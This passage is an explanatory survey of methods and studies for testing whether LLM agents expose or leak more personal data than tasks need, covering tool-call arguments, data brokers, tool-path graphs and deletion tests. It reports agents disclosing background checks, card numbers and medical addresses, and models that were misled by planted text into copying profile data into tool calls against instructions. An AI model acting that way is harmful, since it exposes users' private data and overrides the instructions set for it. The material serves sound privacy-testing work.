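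*AgentSCOPE* (2026) found leaks in the final output in 24% to 40% of scenarios, depending on the model. When it also checked the user's instruction, the queries to tools and the tools' responses, it found at least one violation in about 82% to 94% of scenarios. Some increase was inevitable, because four checks give each scenario more chances to fail than one. But many of the output leaks began earlier, with an overly broad query or an excessive response from a tool.

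*AgentCIScope* gives an example with a recent model, GPT-6 Astra. A personnel officer asked an agent to send an update about a job candidate, using information from emails and documents. The agent retrieved a sensitive background-check record and needlessly disclosed it to the hiring manager.

### Measuring both with fitness data

Kodathala and colleagues measured exposure and leakage for nine models that answered questions about fitness tracker data. They invented ten people with 45 days of data each and wrote ten questions per person. In the raw-context condition, the model received the person's whole record. In the open-tools condition, it could fetch any measurement for any dates. In the third condition, it sent its question to the team's broker, AskWearables, which computed the answer and released it only as the user's permissions allowed.

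A separate leakage test used 300 runs per condition. In one scenario, a scheduling assistant had to write to the user's manager about moving a meeting, and a draft that included sleep figures counted as a leak.

| Condition | Health data delivered per question (median) | Correct answers | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw context | 11,630 characters | 83% | 55.0% |
| Open tools | 666 characters | 82% | 23.7% |
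| AskWearables | 934 characters | 97% | 0.3% (1 run) |

Raw context exposed 12.5 times as much data as the broker, though the ratio depends on the decision to supply all 45 days of data. Open tools delivered less data than the broker because models usually fetched one measurement for a short period. The broker's advantage over open tools was that it limited what a model could fetch.

The broker withheld every figure that would have counted as a leak, so a model could leak only by inventing one. In the single leak, a model wrote in a draft to the manager that the user had slept "about 5 hours", although it had received no sleep figure. The leak rates therefore show that the broker's limits worked, but not that the models became better at withholding personal data.

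The high rates in the other two conditions came from six open-weight models. The three strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, leaked in at most one of 20 runs in any condition. They received the same 11,630 characters as the other models in the raw-context condition, so heavy exposure does not always lead to leakage. For these three models, measuring only leakage would have shown almost no difference between the three designs.

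Withholding data can also make answers worse. On answerable questions from the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA) set, an independent benchmark, accuracy was 50% with the broker and 56% with raw context. Some questions required the number of days on which a measurement had passed a threshold, but the broker released only a yes or no. Others were about "heart rate", but the permissions covered only resting heart rate.

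After Kodathala and colleagues changed the broker, it and raw context both scored 55% on new questions with the open-weight models when answers were graded by the wording of the questions. Under the benchmark's own answer key, which sometimes defines sleep or a period of days differently, the broker still scored lower, at 40% compared with 47% for raw context.

### Comparing tool calls field by field

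A chatbot usually calls a tool by writing a structured record that names the tool and gives a value for each of its inputs, called arguments. The tester can therefore compare fields again, as with a web API. Suppose the source query is "Register Maria Keller on the supplier's website with her job title and mobile number", and the follow-up query asks for her job title only. The tester might record these calls after the follow-up query:

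```json
{"tool": "get_person", "name": "Maria Keller", "fields": "*"}

{"tool": "register_contact", "name": "Maria Keller",
 "job_title": "Head of purchasing", "mobile": "555-0142"}
```

The chatbot then tells the user that Keller is registered. That message discloses no unneeded data, but both calls violate the exclusion relation. The first requests every field in her record (the asterisk means "all"), and the second sends her mobile number to the supplier. The tester should first check whether the supplier's website requires a mobile number. If it does, the task needs the number even though the user didn't mention it.

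Checking each step also helps to locate the fault. The fault is in the directory if the chatbot requests only the job title but receives the whole record, and in the chatbot if it requests the whole record from a directory that can return single fields.

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents obtain more data than a task needs. In some cases, the agent could ask a data tool for either a list of the needed fields or all of them, and the researchers checked that the shorter list was enough to complete the task. Other cases involved irrelevant files or records from the wrong dates. Ten agents obtained data outside the scope of the task in 6.8% to 52.0% of the 1,182 cases.

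A small Llama model had the lowest rate of obtaining unneeded data, but it completed only 54% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had both the highest rate and the highest completion rate, 86%. GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks but obtained unneeded data in only 20.6% of cases, so an agent can be useful without collecting so much. The researchers designed the cases to offer unneeded data, so these rates don't measure how often agents collect it in ordinary use.

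*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) examined the arguments that models send to tools. It tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, on 20 everyday requests containing personal information. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included at least one sensitive item that wasn't needed. With instructions to protect privacy, this fell to between 36% and 76%.

In one example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist's office, and the agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer centre, although the service needs only the city. A test that compared only field names would miss this, because the `location` field is necessary and only its value is too detailed. The tester also has to compare how detailed the values are. Fields for notes, titles and search terms contain ordinary prose, so a judge model has to check them, as it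 does the chatbot's answers.

Li and Xu's software rewrites arguments before they reach the tool, for example by replacing the address with "New York, NY". On 307 calls, it reduced Li and Xu's score for unnecessary sensitive data by 81% to 92%, and all the rewritten arguments remained valid for the tools. The results may still be less useful, for example when a user wants the forecast for a particular district.

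An application that displays only a chatbot's final reply can hide from the user what personal data the chatbot put in its tool-call arguments. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models invented user profiles and tasks containing misleading text, which claimed that profile details were required. All five models tested copied profile values into tool-call arguments at least some of the time, even when their instructions prohibited it. Because the tasks included misleading text, the rates are not suitable as estimates for ordinary requests.

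Even calls that contain only necessary fields can reveal personal information when combined. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, had models guess 17 attributes of invented users from records of tool calls. The guesses were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 18.0% without the records. Combining each user's calls from four areas, such as travel and health, raised accuracy to 32.8%. The effect is modest, and exact identifiers remained almost impossible to infer. However, comparing the calls one field at a time would not detect this effect.

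### Following data from one tool to another

*AgentRaft* uses a graph of tool functions to find which of many tool combinations can pass personal data to an outsider. An arrow connects one function to another if the output of the first can supply the input of the second, as when an agent reads a file and then emails part of it.

To build the graph, a program first finds pairs of functions with compatible data types, and a language model removes the pairs that make no sense. The program then lists the paths from functions that retrieve a user's data to functions that send data to someone else. For each path, another language model writes realistic requests that should make the agent follow it.

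In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to take the payment date and amount from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The agent also sends the card number and security code. Let T be the retrieved data that the agent sends, I the data that the user asked it to send, and N any other data that the task cannot do without. The over-exposed data is

T \ (I ∪ N)

AgentRaft chooses I, the fields the user wants to send, before it writes the request, so only N, the extra fields the agent needs to fulfill the request, has to be judged. Three language models vote on whether omitting each extra field would prevent the agent from fulfilling the request. In one group of 100 test requests, the vote had an F1 score of 97.9 out of 100 against human labels, while the individual models scored 88.9 to 90.7.

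AgentRaft tested 474 paths with five requests each and reported over-exposure on 319. People confirmed 295 of these, or 92.5%. The number of faulty paths it missed is unknown. In a separate comparison, 150 requests based on the graph exposed 75 of 76 known faulty paths, while 300 randomly generated requests exposed no more than about a fifth of them. This comparison favours AgentRaft, because AgentRaft had originally found those 76 paths.

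The researchers also ran five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, in the same simulated environment. Data was over-exposed on 759 of the 2,337 paths they followed, or 32.5%. A path counted if any of its five requests caused over-exposure. The share of individual requests that did so ranged from 11.7% for Claude Code to 33.6% for Codex.

All five agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so these differences come from the software around it. The figures therefore do not show how Claude Code or Codex behaves with its maker's own models.

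AgentRaft could support a narrowing test with little change. The tester would keep the path and the record fixed, remove one field from I, and check whether that field disappears from the outgoing call.

### Deleting items from the model's context

AgentRaft's judges predict what would happen if the agent omitted a field. A tester can instead delete the field from the model's context, which is everything the model receives before it answers, and run the model again with the same question. EDEFuzz does much the same with a web page.

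Requiring an identical answer would class every detail that the chatbot volunteers as needed, so the tester should check instead whether the answer still does what the user asked. Let p(X) be the probability of an acceptable answer when the context is X. An item d is unneeded if

p(X without d) ≥ p(X)

The inequality allows for answers to improve when irrelevant information is removed. In *SPILLage* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, removing irrelevant information from users' requests raised task success by up to 17.9%.

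Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, applied deletion to prompts that people had written to chatbots. Their procedure looks for the least revealing version of a prompt that still produces a useful answer:

1. A model finds the personal details in the prompt.
2. The software tests each detail alone, first replacing it with a placeholder such as "[NAME1]" and then with a vaguer description. If the answer fails both times, the detail stays.
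3. The software hides all the other details as far as the first tests allow, and restores them step by step until the answer is acceptable.

For open-ended requests, GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers with 85.7% of the details replaced by placeholders and another 8.6% made vaguer. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed all but 19.3% of the details. The amount of data a task needs therefore depends partly on the model, so a tester can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

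Before judging an answer to an open-ended request, the software replaced the placeholders with the original details. If a user wanted a letter addressed to Keller, the model could write it to "[NAME1]" and the finished letter would still contain her name. The 85.7% therefore measures how much the model did not need to read, though the answers may still have needed those details.

Zhou and colleagues also had models predict which details they could do without. The models often chose a vaguer description when a placeholder would have worked, so they usually revealed more than necessary. This is a reason to test whether a detail is needed by deleting it rather than by asking a model. The result is weaker evidence against AgentRaft's vote, because that vote is about what a recipient needs and it agreed well with human labels.

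### Random variation and redundant facts

Random variation can make an unneeded item look necessary. Suppose a model answers a question acceptably 90% of the time, and none of the 20 items in its context affects this. If the tester runs the question once with each item deleted in turn, about two of the 20 runs will fail by chance, and the tester will wrongly class the items deleted in those runs as needed.

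Requiring several good answers in a row can make it more common to mistake an irrelevant detail for a necessary one. For questions with one right answer, Zhou and colleagues accepted a shortened prompt only if the model answered correctly five times out of five. A model that is right 90% of the time would fail that test in about 41% of cases (1 − 0.9⁵), even if the deleted detail was irrelevant. They reduced the problem by using only questions that every model had answered correctly five times with the full prompt.

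They judged each answer to an open-ended request only once, which can cause the opposite error. The search starts with the most heavily redacted version and stops at the first one that passes. If each inadequate version has a 10% chance of passing by mistake, independently, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The 85.7% may therefore be somewhat too high. A tester can reduce this risk by rerunning the chosen version several times and comparing its success rate with the full prompt's.

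Dong and colleagues show why repeated runs of the unaltered input matter too. They changed the income in an invented profile and compared the tool-call arguments. The arguments differed in all 120 comparisons between runs with the same income, mainly in the free text and a review-status field, so the differences in 58 of 60 comparisons between incomes do not show that income influenced them. The product tier, the field most likely to depend on income, was the same in all 60 calls. It changed as expected in a control experiment where the instructions allowed it to depend on income, so the test could have detected such an effect.

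Redundant facts cause errors that repeating the test won't fix, and EDEFuzz had the same problem when it deleted one field at a time. If Keller's record contains both her age and her date of birth, the chatbot can still say how old she is after the tester deletes either one, so each looks unneeded even though the chatbot needs one of them.

After a tester deletes a fact from a record, the chatbot can still recover it by inference or by calling another tool. For example, if the record includes a person's office address, the chatbot can name the city even after the tester deletes the city field. The tester should therefore check whether the remaining facts imply the deleted one and record any new tool calls that follow the deletion.

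Testing every combination takes even longer than it does with web fields. With three options for each detail (keep it, make it vaguer or replace it), ten details give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of a prompt. The tester can again delete all the apparently unneeded details at once and, if the answer fails, restore them one at a time until it succeeds.

This can leave more than one correct result, since either Keller's age or her date of birth would be enough. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues allows several minimal sets of data. A tester can then choose the less revealing one, which here is her age.
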